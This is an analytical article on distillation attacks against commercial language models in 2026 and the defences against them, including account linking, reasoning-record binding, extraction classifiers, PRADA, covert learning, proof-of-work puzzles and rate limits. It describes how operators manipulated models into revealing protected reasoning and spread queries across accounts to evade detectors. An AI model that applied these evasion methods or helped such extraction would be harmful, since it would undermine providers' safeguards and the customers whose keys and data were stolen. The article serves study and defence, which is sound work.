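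Google and OpenAI also reported distillation attacks in February 2026, and OpenAI had been drawing attention to them since early 2025. In its February 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described the extraction of a model's written reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of the problem.

### Tracing accounts to a company

Anthropic compared the accounts' IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure they used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

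The DeepSeek accounts sent matching traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used details in the requests to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and later matched its timing to the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

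Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good evidence that one operator controlled a group of accounts, but weaker evidence of who received the answers, because one reseller can serve several companies. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The links to named staff are more specific, but Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the logs, so outsiders cannot check it.

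On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA also accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's September report. However, Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies' accusations may not be independent confirmation.

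Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a reply from the companies Anthropic accuses. One of them, Z.ai (Zhipu), did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

### Resale networks

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The companies mostly reached it through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access. According to Anthropic, these services use false identities, stolen payment cards and API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

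Stolen keys and keys issued under false names both pass the gateway's identity check. Stricter checks at registration help more against false names than stricter checks on each request. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which resellers had exploited most often. By September it could also require users to verify their identity if their accounts showed signs of resale or of operating from an unsupported country, and it banned those who failed.

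Some companies obtained conversations with Claude without needing accounts of their own. SenseTime's training data included conversations bought from data vendors, which got them from applications and routing services that logged what their users sent and received. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic believes it did so to collect such conversations. In these cases, real people asked the questions for ordinary reasons, and the copying happened after the answers had left Anthropic's systems.

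### Why a single account looks ordinary

The February campaigns were enormous in total but not per account:

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000 \text{ exchanges}}{24{,}000 \text{ accounts}} \approx 670 \text{ exchanges per account}$$

Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. Spread over a month, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, which is light use for a programmer with an AI coding tool.

The individual prompts were just as unremarkable. Anthropic's example, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning, could have come from many legitimate customers. Anthropic recognised a campaign only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

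The September report contains enough detail to estimate the load per account in four other cases.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

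A limit of 500 requests a day would have restricted Alibaba's accounts at their peak but would not have affected the average account in the other three campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the Moonshot traffic would make the service useless for almost everyone.

The Moonshot requests would also have been hard to identify from their content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came from customers doing real work, so each would have looked like an ordinary question. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek did the same. Both companies sent sensitive customer data to a competitor, including working passwords for other organisations' systems.

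### Linking accounts

A provider can spot a coordinated campaign more easily by comparing accounts with one another. Suppose one legitimate account in 1,000 uses a certain unusual prompt. Among 500 unrelated accounts, the provider would expect to find it in none or one. If 400 of 500 accounts that share a payment method use that prompt, coincidence is implausible, even though each account looks harmless on its own.

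Anthropic looks for signs of proxy networks in account metadata and tries to attribute the activity to one organisation, so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts at once. This extends NIST's contextual trust algorithm from the history of one requester to the history of a group. Academic extraction detectors usually examine the queries from one account, so they have less evidence to use in a campaign like Moonshot's.

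Linking accounts can wrongly group legitimate users. Employees of one company, or students on one course, may share an internet address, a payment card and a standard prompt, so the provider needs several kinds of evidence before it treats such a group as a single attacker. It also has to repeat the work when an attacker switches accounts. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

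In October Anthropic reported that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Some bans came less than two hours after a campaign began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Speed matters because attackers can still use the answers they collected before a ban. At Alibaba's peak rate of almost 3 million exchanges a day, two hours would yield about 250,000 exchanges, more than the entire DeepSeek campaign in the February report.

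### Binding reasoning to its owner

Claude often writes out its reasoning before it answers. Distillers value this reasoning more than the answer because another model can learn to imitate the intermediate steps. Anthropic therefore encrypts it. A developer's program receives the reasoning as a block of data, which the developer cannot read, and sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue its earlier line of thought.

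But Claude has to read the record to use it, and several companies manipulated the model into revealing reasoning that they could not decrypt themselves. OpenAI faced a similar campaign that began in July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators obtained the protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. The leak therefore occurred within sessions that had passed the ordinary access checks.

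Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, announced new methods against this kind of extraction. One group of measures restricts where a reasoning record can be used. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes two checks:

1. The API verifies that a record comes back with the same operator instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let the request continue without the record.
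2. The API verifies that the record comes from the same account or a linked one. Accounts within one parent organisation are linked automatically. If the record belongs to an unrelated account, the API removes it and processes the rest of the request.

Anthropic also prevents older models with weaker safeguards from reading records made by newer ones. Together, these rules apply least privilege to data the customer already holds. A customer can use a record only with the matching account and conversation. The account check also makes stolen records less useful after a ban, because the attacker can't simply continue with them from a new account.

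Anthropic introduced the rules in stages. At first, the check on earlier messages covered only API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because most of the abuse came from new accounts. It covers every API account on the later Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The check on the owner applies to Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

OpenAI described a similar design on 20 November. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and the API discards the reasoning if someone changes the earlier messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI also trained the models to refuse extraction requests and screened prompts and answers.

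OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI ran the tests internally and chose the attackers. At a 0.2% success rate, a million attempts would still produce 2,000 successes, so OpenAI still needs to find and ban the accounts responsible. It takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

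### Classifiers and the base rate

Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic considers the system roughly as robust as its safeguards against help with biological weapons. The computation this screening requires depends on how much traffic each stage inspects.

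The rarer extraction is, the less the provider can trust a flag. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 0.1% are extraction attempts, and its classifier catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Legitimate | 99,900 | 99,800,100 | 99,900,000 |

The classifier raises 189,900 flags, and only 47% of them are correct. These numbers are illustrative, apart from the false-positive rate, which is the upper limit that Anthropic reported. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are extraction, *s* the share of extraction that the classifier catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

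$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

A provider can raise the share of correct flags with the same classifier by first checking accounts that already appear suspicious. Suppose account linking identifies a group that sends a million requests, 10% of them extraction. The classifier would flag 90,000 extraction requests and only 900 legitimate ones, so 99% of the flags would be correct. Extraction outside the group would still need separate detection.

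Repeated flags are also more informative than a single one. At a 90% detection rate, an account that sends 670 extraction requests would collect about 603 flags. An ordinary account with as many requests would collect 0.67 on average. Banning accounts after one flag would therefore ban about half of such ordinary accounts, while waiting for 20 flags would spare nearly all of them.

That calculation assumes that false flags are spread randomly across customers, which is probably wrong. A researcher who studies how models reason, or a teacher who always asks for every step of a solution, may routinely write prompts that resemble extraction. The false-flag rate can therefore average 0.1% overall but be much higher for a small group of customers, who are also the most likely to reach the threshold for a ban.

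The false positives have mattered more since Anthropic began charging for some blocked requests on 24 September 2026. According to KultureGeek, the charge applies only to requests that a filter stops before Claude answers, and only if Anthropic estimates the filter's error rate to be below 0.1%. The purpose is to make repeated attempts expensive. In the example of 100 million requests, however, legitimate customers would pay more than half of the charges. Most of them would pay for a single blocked request, but a customer whose normal work resembles extraction would pay repeatedly.

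Anthropic also caps usage by persistent abusers. A cap is less drastic than a ban when the evidence is uncertain, because a customer who turns out to be legitimate keeps some access. The cap also limits how much an attacker can collect while Anthropic investigates.

### The claimed fall in harvested reasoning

Anthropic estimates that its measures have cut the rate at which distillers extract reasoning tokens by a factor of 10 to 100. It describes this as early evidence. Anthropic made the measurements itself, on its own platform, and no independent audit has confirmed them.

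The remaining share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. If the fall applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, with 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges would still reveal the model's reasoning. The upper figure is close to the total for all three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a campaign that switched to a method its classifiers missed would look like a success for the defences in these figures. Distillers may also have gone elsewhere. According to the September report, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Total distillation may therefore have fallen by less than distillation of Claude. Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold, according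 to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

The measure also leaves out final answers. Distillers can train on these too, and the binding of reasoning records does nothing to protect them.

### What the defences cost

Anthropic says that it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The newspaper Vedomosti calculated from Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing that users who broke the company's access rules brought in between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion from January to September, or 5% to 7% of revenue, as reported in Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*. This figure includes all unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries, so distillation accounts for only part of it. Anthropic explained that it continues to receive payments from offenders until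 it identifies and blocks them.

Fraudulent accounts pay for their tokens unless they use stolen cards, so Anthropic has a financial reason to be slow to block them. But distillation traffic also occupies processors, so when demand exceeds capacity, blocking it raises throughput for other customers.

Legitimate developers lost some functions because the check on earlier messages conflicts with edits to a running conversation. Many programs make such edits, for example to replace old messages with a summary, add reminders or change the available tools. Anthropic offers its own functions for summarising conversations and changing tools, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them.

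A developer who lets the API drop a reasoning record avoids the error, but Claude can then no longer see its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that the number of output tokens can rise significantly. If Claude had to write 1,000 extra tokens at 20 milliseconds each, the user would wait another 20 seconds. The same can happen when someone switches accounts in the middle of a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Leaving earlier messages unchanged may slightly reduce cost and response time, because the API can reuse work it has already done on them.

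### How much a competitor gains

Many critics call the complaint hypocritical. American laboratories trained their models on books, articles and computer code, often without asking the people who wrote them, and now object when others train on those models' output. Training on another model's output is also common. Laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, notes that prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. The critics have a reasonable point about fairness, but it does not excuse the use of stolen cards and API keys, which also harms people who have no part in the dispute.

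There is less agreement about how much the campaigns helped. Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on American models. It has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. Interconnects considers the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek too few to matter much, but describes the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns as broader. The number of exchanges is only a rough guide, because the result also depends, according to the Frontier Model Forum, on how much computing power the copying company has for training.

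Anthropic's September report refers to internal research in which a model gained significantly from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The research also found that the gains spread beyond the subjects in the training data, so a model could become more capable in biology or cybersecurity even if the exchanges contained little about either. The report does not include the experiments, so the size of these effects is hard to judge.

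In November, OpenAI gave more detail about its study. Each training run started with the same pretrained student model. In one condition, the student learned from what a customer can normally see (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools). In the other, it also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. Students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and they kept their advantage after reinforcement learning when given more computation per answer.

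This comparison supports the decision to protect reasoning records, but it does not show how much DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other company gained. It measures the extra benefit of exact reasoning over visible output, and a student model can learn from visible output too.

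## Query monitoring and proof of work: making copying slower

A provider that cannot withhold the answers customers pay for can still try to make collecting them slower or more expensive. Some defences watch the sequence of a customer's queries for signs of copying. Others limit the number of queries, or make the customer's computer do work before it receives an answer. Researchers tested most of these ideas on image classifiers, where an attacker's queries often look strange, but the prompts used to distil a language model usually look ordinary.

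### How PRADA recognises unusual queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of the first general detectors of extraction. It assumes an attacker with only a few real images, who sends these first and then sends artificial images made by altering them. This tends to produce regular distances between one query and the next. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), as distances between random points in a box nearly do.

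PRADA keeps a separate record for each client and works as follows:

1. When an image arrives, the model classifies it. PRADA then measures the distance to the most similar stored image from the same client and class.
2. It adds this distance to a list. It also stores the image for later comparisons, unless it is very close to an earlier one.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes extreme values and calculates how well the rest fit a normal distribution.
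4. If the fit falls below a threshold, PRADA raises an alarm.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the average distance, and the constants *aᵢ* come from the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. *W* lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit.

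The team tested PRADA on a model that read handwritten digits and one that recognised German traffic signs. On the digit model, with a threshold of 0.96, it detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after they switched from real to artificial images at query 100. An attack by Tramèr and colleagues went undetected for 5,560 queries because it began with 5,000 random images. PRADA raised no false alarms in this test.

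The traffic-sign model was harder to protect. At the highest threshold that caused no false alarms, 0.87, PRADA missed one of four attacks, which Juuti and colleagues had designed. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four but caused false alarms in 0.1% of cases. That rate excludes a realistic situation in which PRADA raised many more false alarms, when a car approaching a road sign sends a series of nearly identical pictures. The distances between these pictures are far from normally distributed.

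The false-alarm rate is per block of 50 queries. A service with a million legitimate queries a day has 20,000 such blocks, so a rate of 0.1% would produce about 20 false alarms a day. Storage grows with the number of customers. Monitoring a client who sent 6,000 traffic-sign images required about 28 MB. Juuti and colleagues considered this reasonable for a few hundred clients, but a million such clients would require about 28 TB.

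### What later tests found

PRADA did badly against newer attacks. *ES Attack* (2020) tested it on 300,000 artificial images, and PRADA detected none. The paper also judged PRADA's response time too high for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for detecting general copying methods such as KnockoffNets, in which an attacker sends photographs from other sources and trains a model on the answers.

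Many detectors share this weakness. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), most existing defences assume that an attacker's queries come from a different distribution than ordinary ones. That may be true when an attacker without medical images tries to copy a medical classifier, but it is a poor assumption when an attacker copies a language model's programming skill by asking ordinary programming questions.

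Juuti and colleagues recognised some of these limits. They estimated that an attacker who knew how PRADA worked could evade detection, but would need at least three to ten additional queries for each useful one. They also noted that an attacker with enough accounts could avoid PRADA altogether, because it examines each client separately.

### Why watching queries cannot always work

Cryptographers have shown that, under a standard assumption, some extraction cannot be detected from the queries alone. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) starts from a different problem, in which a biologist wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity while competitors can see every experiment. The biologist needs experiments whose results are useful only to someone who knows how they were chosen. Someone extracting a model needs the same of their queries when the provider monitors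 them.

Their construction relies on the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) problem. Someone secretly chooses positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, a solver is told whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. If the secret positions are the first and third, the answer for 1011 is "even", because both bits are 1. If every answer were correct, the solver could find the positions by solving linear equations, much as in the attack on the lender's model. But some answers are wrong, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the positions when that happens.

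Canetti and Karchmer used this difficulty to disguise a learner's queries, so that any observer with realistic computing power sees what look like random queries and their answers. It follows that a monitor must treat the learner much like a customer who really does send random queries:

$$\left|P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{disguised extraction}) - P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{random customer})\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

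where *ε* becomes negligible as the underlying problem grows. If a monitor catches 90% of disguised extraction attempts, it will also flag about 90% of these customers. If it leaves the customers alone, it will miss nearly all of the extraction.

The result depends on several assumptions. LPN has to be as hard as cryptographers believe, and the version for decision trees needs a stronger form of that assumption. The model must give yes-or-no answers, and a decision tree of moderate size must be able to imitate it, or the copy will be poor. The extractor must be free to submit any input. The innocent customers must send uniformly random bit strings, so that disguised queries blend in with theirs.

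Under its assumptions, the theorem shows that no efficient monitor can be guaranteed to catch every extraction attempt on every kind of model without disturbing ordinary customers. It does not show that anyone can copy Claude or GPT undetected, because customers of a language model do not send random bits, and a provider would notice someone who did. It also covers only monitors that examine queries and answers. A provider can also use payment records, network addresses and links between accounts, as Anthropic did against the campaigns of 2026, or limit each customer's queries.

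### A puzzle before each answer

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues proposed making queries require more computation from customers instead of deciding which customers to block. Their system gives the customer's computer a puzzle and releases the model's answer only once the computer has solved it. Cryptographers first suggested such puzzles in the early 1990s to discourage junk email, since a second of computation per message hardly matters to someone sending one message but adds up for someone sending a million.

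The system uses a puzzle called HashCash, which later became the basis of bitcoin mining. The server sends a random challenge *c*, and the client must find a string *s* such that the hash *H*(*c*, *s*) begins with *k* zero bits. The only practical method is to keep trying. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected number of attempts is

$$E[\text{attempts}] = 2^k$$

Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the client's expected work, while the server can always check a solution with a single hash. The times below assume a client that makes a million attempts per second.

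| Zero bits required | Expected attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.05 seconds |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 2.1 seconds |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | 4.2 seconds |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 18 minutes |

The original HashCash program counted zeros in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits, so each additional zero multiplied the work by 16. Dziedzic and colleagues found that five zeros usually took less than a second and seven could take 511 seconds. They counted binary zeros instead to control the delay more precisely.

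The time needed to solve a puzzle varies by chance. The probability that it exceeds *m* times the average is about *e*⁻ᵐ, so a puzzle that averages one second would add more than 4.6 seconds to one request in a hundred. A provider could reduce this tail latency by replacing the puzzle with 16 that are each four bits easier. The average total solving time would stay the same, but the typical deviation from it would fall to a quarter.

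### Measuring how much a query reveals

To spare ordinary customers, the system sets harder puzzles for accounts whose queries have revealed more information than usual. It estimates how much each query reveals using PATE, a method from data privacy research. The provider splits its training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers for two of their datasets and 50 for a third. The teachers vote on every query, and the more they disagree, the more information the query is estimated to reveal. The customer still receives the original model's answer, so accuracy does not fall.

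PATE measures disagreement by asking how easily random noise could change the outcome of the vote. If *n*\* teachers vote for the winning class and *nᵢ* for class *i*, the probability is approximately

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq *}\operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n_* - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where *σ* is the amount of noise and erfc is a standard function that shrinks quickly as the lead grows. Suppose 250 teachers classify a handwritten digit, with *σ* = 10. If 240 vote for "5" and 10 for "6", *q* is practically zero. If the vote is 140 to 110, *q* is about 0.02, and at 130 to 120 it is 0.24. The system converts this probability into a privacy cost and adds it to the account's total.

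The provider also estimates, from past customers, what the total should be after a given number of queries. If *x* is the difference between the actual and expected totals, the time the puzzle should take is proportional to

$$f(x) = a^x$$

Dziedzic and colleagues set *a* to 1.0075, so every 93 units of difference add one zero bit to the puzzle, which doubles the work. The formula uses the absolute difference, so a customer whose queries reveal less than expected also gets harder puzzles. If legitimate customers vary a lot, Dziedzic and colleagues suggest defining a range of normal totals instead of a single expected value.

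### Which attacks slowed down

The team compared the total time for a series of queries with and without puzzles. An "ordinary customer" in these tests sent randomly chosen images of the kind the model was trained on.

| Client | Images sent | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Same kind as the training data | 1.14× | 1.03× | 1.23× |
| MixMatch attack | Same kind as the training data | 1.14× | 1.03× | 1.24× |
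| Jacobian attack | A few real images and altered versions | 1.24× | 7.7× | 1.35× |
| Knockoff attack | Images from another dataset | 289× | 40× | 161× |
| DataFree attack | Artificial images | 19× | 4.8× | 9.2× |

The puzzles worked as intended against attackers without suitable data. They lengthened a Knockoff attack on the digit model from 74 seconds to almost six hours, while adding only ten seconds in total for an ordinary customer making the same number of queries.

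But the most effective attack, MixMatch, was hardly slower than ordinary use. It needs few queries because it combines the model's answers with additional unlabelled images. With 8,000 queries, it copied the digit model with 99.5% accuracy, and the puzzles added about one millisecond per query. With only 100 queries, too few for PRADA to begin its test, it still reached 98.0%. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker may be unable to collect enough images of the right kind. That obstacle is much smaller for language models, because prompts written by real users, such as those that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, are the kind of data the service normally receives.

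### Who waits and who pays

The customer's computer solves the puzzle, but the provider runs the teachers. Classifying 64 house numbers took 0.25 seconds without the privacy measure and 2.17 seconds with it. For the digit model, the time rose from 0.21 to 0.46 seconds. If the teachers ran on the same processors as the model, throughput would fall by 54% to 88%, depending on the dataset. Simpler measures, such as how evenly the model spreads its probabilities across the classes, added no noticeable time. They are less secure because customers can calculate them from any probabilities the service returns.

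In this design, the model starts only after the client solves the puzzle. For a language model with a time to first token of 500 milliseconds, a one-second puzzle would triple that delay and make a 6.5-second answer take about 15% longer. The provider could hide much of the delay by computing the answer while the client works on the puzzle. It would then use GPU time on answers that some clients never unlock, and customers would still have to finish the puzzle before reading the first words.

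A long delay may also cost an attacker very little. With puzzles, the slowest Knockoff attack on the object classifier took almost 24 hours to send 30,000 queries. If a rented processor costs five cents an hour, the computing would cost about $1.20. With 24 processors and enough simultaneous requests, the attack would take about an hour at the same price. Customers with old phones would wait longer for the same answer than those with fast computers.

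The provider could raise the attacker's bill to about $1,200 by adding ten bits to every puzzle, which multiplies the work by 1,024. In the tests on the object classifier, the puzzles added nearly four milliseconds to each ordinary query, and ten more bits would increase that delay to almost four seconds. Since stronger puzzles increase both the attacker's bill and the delay for customers, they only help if the privacy measure separates the two groups well.

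Splitting queries across many accounts weakens the defence further because puzzle difficulty depends on each account's total. Suppose an attacker's queries exceed the expected privacy cost by 930 units. On one account, the last puzzle would take about 1,000 times the basic amount of work. Split equally across ten accounts, the queries would exceed the expected cost by only 93 units per account, and the last puzzles would take twice the basic amount. Dziedzic and colleagues note that the attacker must still solve puzzles on every account. They also suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, which would remove the advantage of using several accounts, but they did not test this. Neither version would slow an attacker whose individual queries all look ordinary. A provider that can link accounts could instead calculate the total for the whole group.

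A deposit for each account would raise the cost of opening thousands of them. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reviews blockchain-based AI projects, many of which require participants to lock up money. In one, Fraction AI, people who contribute poor training data can lose part of their deposit. If a language-model provider asked for $20 per account, 24,000 accounts would tie up $480,000. Honest customers would eventually get their money back, whereas the energy spent on puzzles is lost. However, the provider would need reliable evidence before keeping anyone's deposit, and attackers could pay the deposits with stolen cards.

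### Rate limits and altered answers

A rate limit is much simpler than a puzzle. In a common design, the gateway gives each account an allowance of up to *B* requests, which refills at *r* requests per unit of time. Over a period *t*, the account can make no more than

$$B + rt$$

requests. An allowance of 50 that refills at 20 an hour permits at most 530 requests in a day. Providers of language models often limit tokens as well, because one answer may be a thousand times as long as another.

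Checking the limit takes almost no time, since the gateway only reads and updates a counter. If several gateways serve the same account, sharing one counter may add a trip across the network. Each gateway can instead keep its own counter and synchronise it every few seconds, but the account may then briefly exceed its limit. Most customers notice no delay. Those who reach the limit have to wait or ask for a higher one, and the provider can check who they are before raising it.

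An attacker collecting *N* answers through *A* accounts, each limited to *L* requests a day, needs *N*/(*A* × *L*) days. At 500 requests per account a day, collecting 150,000 answers would take 300 days with one account but one day with 300 accounts. With the 3,500 accounts it used on its busiest day, Alibaba could have collected all 151 million of its exchanges under this limit in 86 days, about as long as its campaign lasted. So a rate limit works best when the provider makes it hard to open new accounts. The provider does not have to judge what the queries reveal, so the limit slows MixMatch as much as any other attack with the same number of queries.

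Output perturbation, which alters the model's answers, reduces accuracy rather than speed, as does the noise that can blur a copied last layer. Attackers may not need the probabilities. *D-ADD* reports that changes which leave the most likely class in place offer almost no protection against attacks that use only that class. In *ES Attack*, rounding the probabilities reduced the accuracy of a copied house-number model only from 93.2% to 92.6%. Returning only the highest probabilities reduced it to 88.8%.

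Changing the predicted class as well would damage the copy more, but it would give some customers wrong answers. Even this has theoretical limits, because Canetti and Karchmer describe learners that have some reliable examples of their own and can detect alterations to the answers that would spoil the copy. The strength of different defences is also hard to compare because, according to *Model Privacy* (2025), the field often lacks standard criteria for evaluating them.

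### Puzzles for language models

Dziedzic and colleagues tested only image classifiers. There appears to be no published test of calibrated proof of work on a language model, including in research from 2025 and 2026, and the method would need major changes first. Running 50 teachers as large as the main model would take about 50 times as much computation as generating the answer. Smaller teachers would need less computation, but their votes would be hard to count when the answers are free text. Two teachers may word the same correct answer differently, and a request for a poem would produce disagreement even though it reveals little about the model's special skills.

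The provider could set the difficulty of the puzzles using the probabilities that the model already calculates for each token, which would take almost no extra computation. But these probabilities also depend on how many ways a text could continue, so customers who write fiction might get harder puzzles than someone collecting solutions to programming exercises to copy the model.

Anthropic's charge for some blocked requests applies a similar idea with money, although it depends on a classifier to identify those requests. One advantage of a computational puzzle over such a charge is that an attacker using a stolen card or API key still has to find the computing power to solve it, whereas the owner would pay the charge.

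## Two-stage classifiers: the cost of inspecting every exchange

A provider that wants to block suspicious requests, or charge for them, has to inspect every exchange, and most exchanges are harmless. Anthropic has published detailed figures on the overhead of such inspection for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers do not look for model extraction, so the figures show the overhead of checking content but don't show how well a check would catch someone copying a model.

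In zero-trust terms, such a classifier is a policy decision point for payload policy, the tier that NIST left out of SP 800-207A. The program that delivers or blocks the answer is the policy enforcement point.

### The first generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models to classify text according to a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited subjects. For example, the list permits high-school chemistry but prohibits the purification of restricted chemicals. They used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer.

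A prototype classifier system was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version used classifiers based on a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It blocked over 95% of automated attempts to obtain prohibited information, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

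Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% overhead from Anthropic's API prices and did not measure delay. The average exchange in their sample had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so nearly all the text the classifiers read was input. The overhead would probably be lower for a service with short prompts and long answers, because a model needs more computing time to write a token than a classifier needs to read one. If prices reflect GPU use, the same GPUs can serve only about 81% (1/1.237) as many requests as they could without the classifiers.

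### Reading the prompt and the answer together

An answer can look harmless on its own but harmful next to the question that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it. Testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per query as in the older design.

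The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older safeguards, because it used a Haiku-sized model to read the answers instead of a smaller one. If the older safeguards added 23.7% to the main model's compute, the exchange classifier would add about 36%.

### A probe of the model's own activations

The main model has already done much of the work that a classifier repeats. As it processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the server normally uses once and discards. A linear probe turns them into a single score:

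$$\text{score}_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here *a*ₜ is the activations at token *t*, the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training, and *σ* converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe that reads every layer would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

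One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the system uses a running average of the scores. When the average passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a stronger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two results, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In tests on stored attack attempts, a combination of this kind did better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

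Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that rents a model through an API cannot build a probe that uses them and has to pay for a separate classifier.

### The expected cost of two stages

Suppose the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first stage escalates a share *p* of exchanges. Every exchange incurs *c*₁, and the escalated ones also incur *c*₂, so the average cost is

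$$C = (1-p)\,c_1 + p\,(c_1 + c_2) = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

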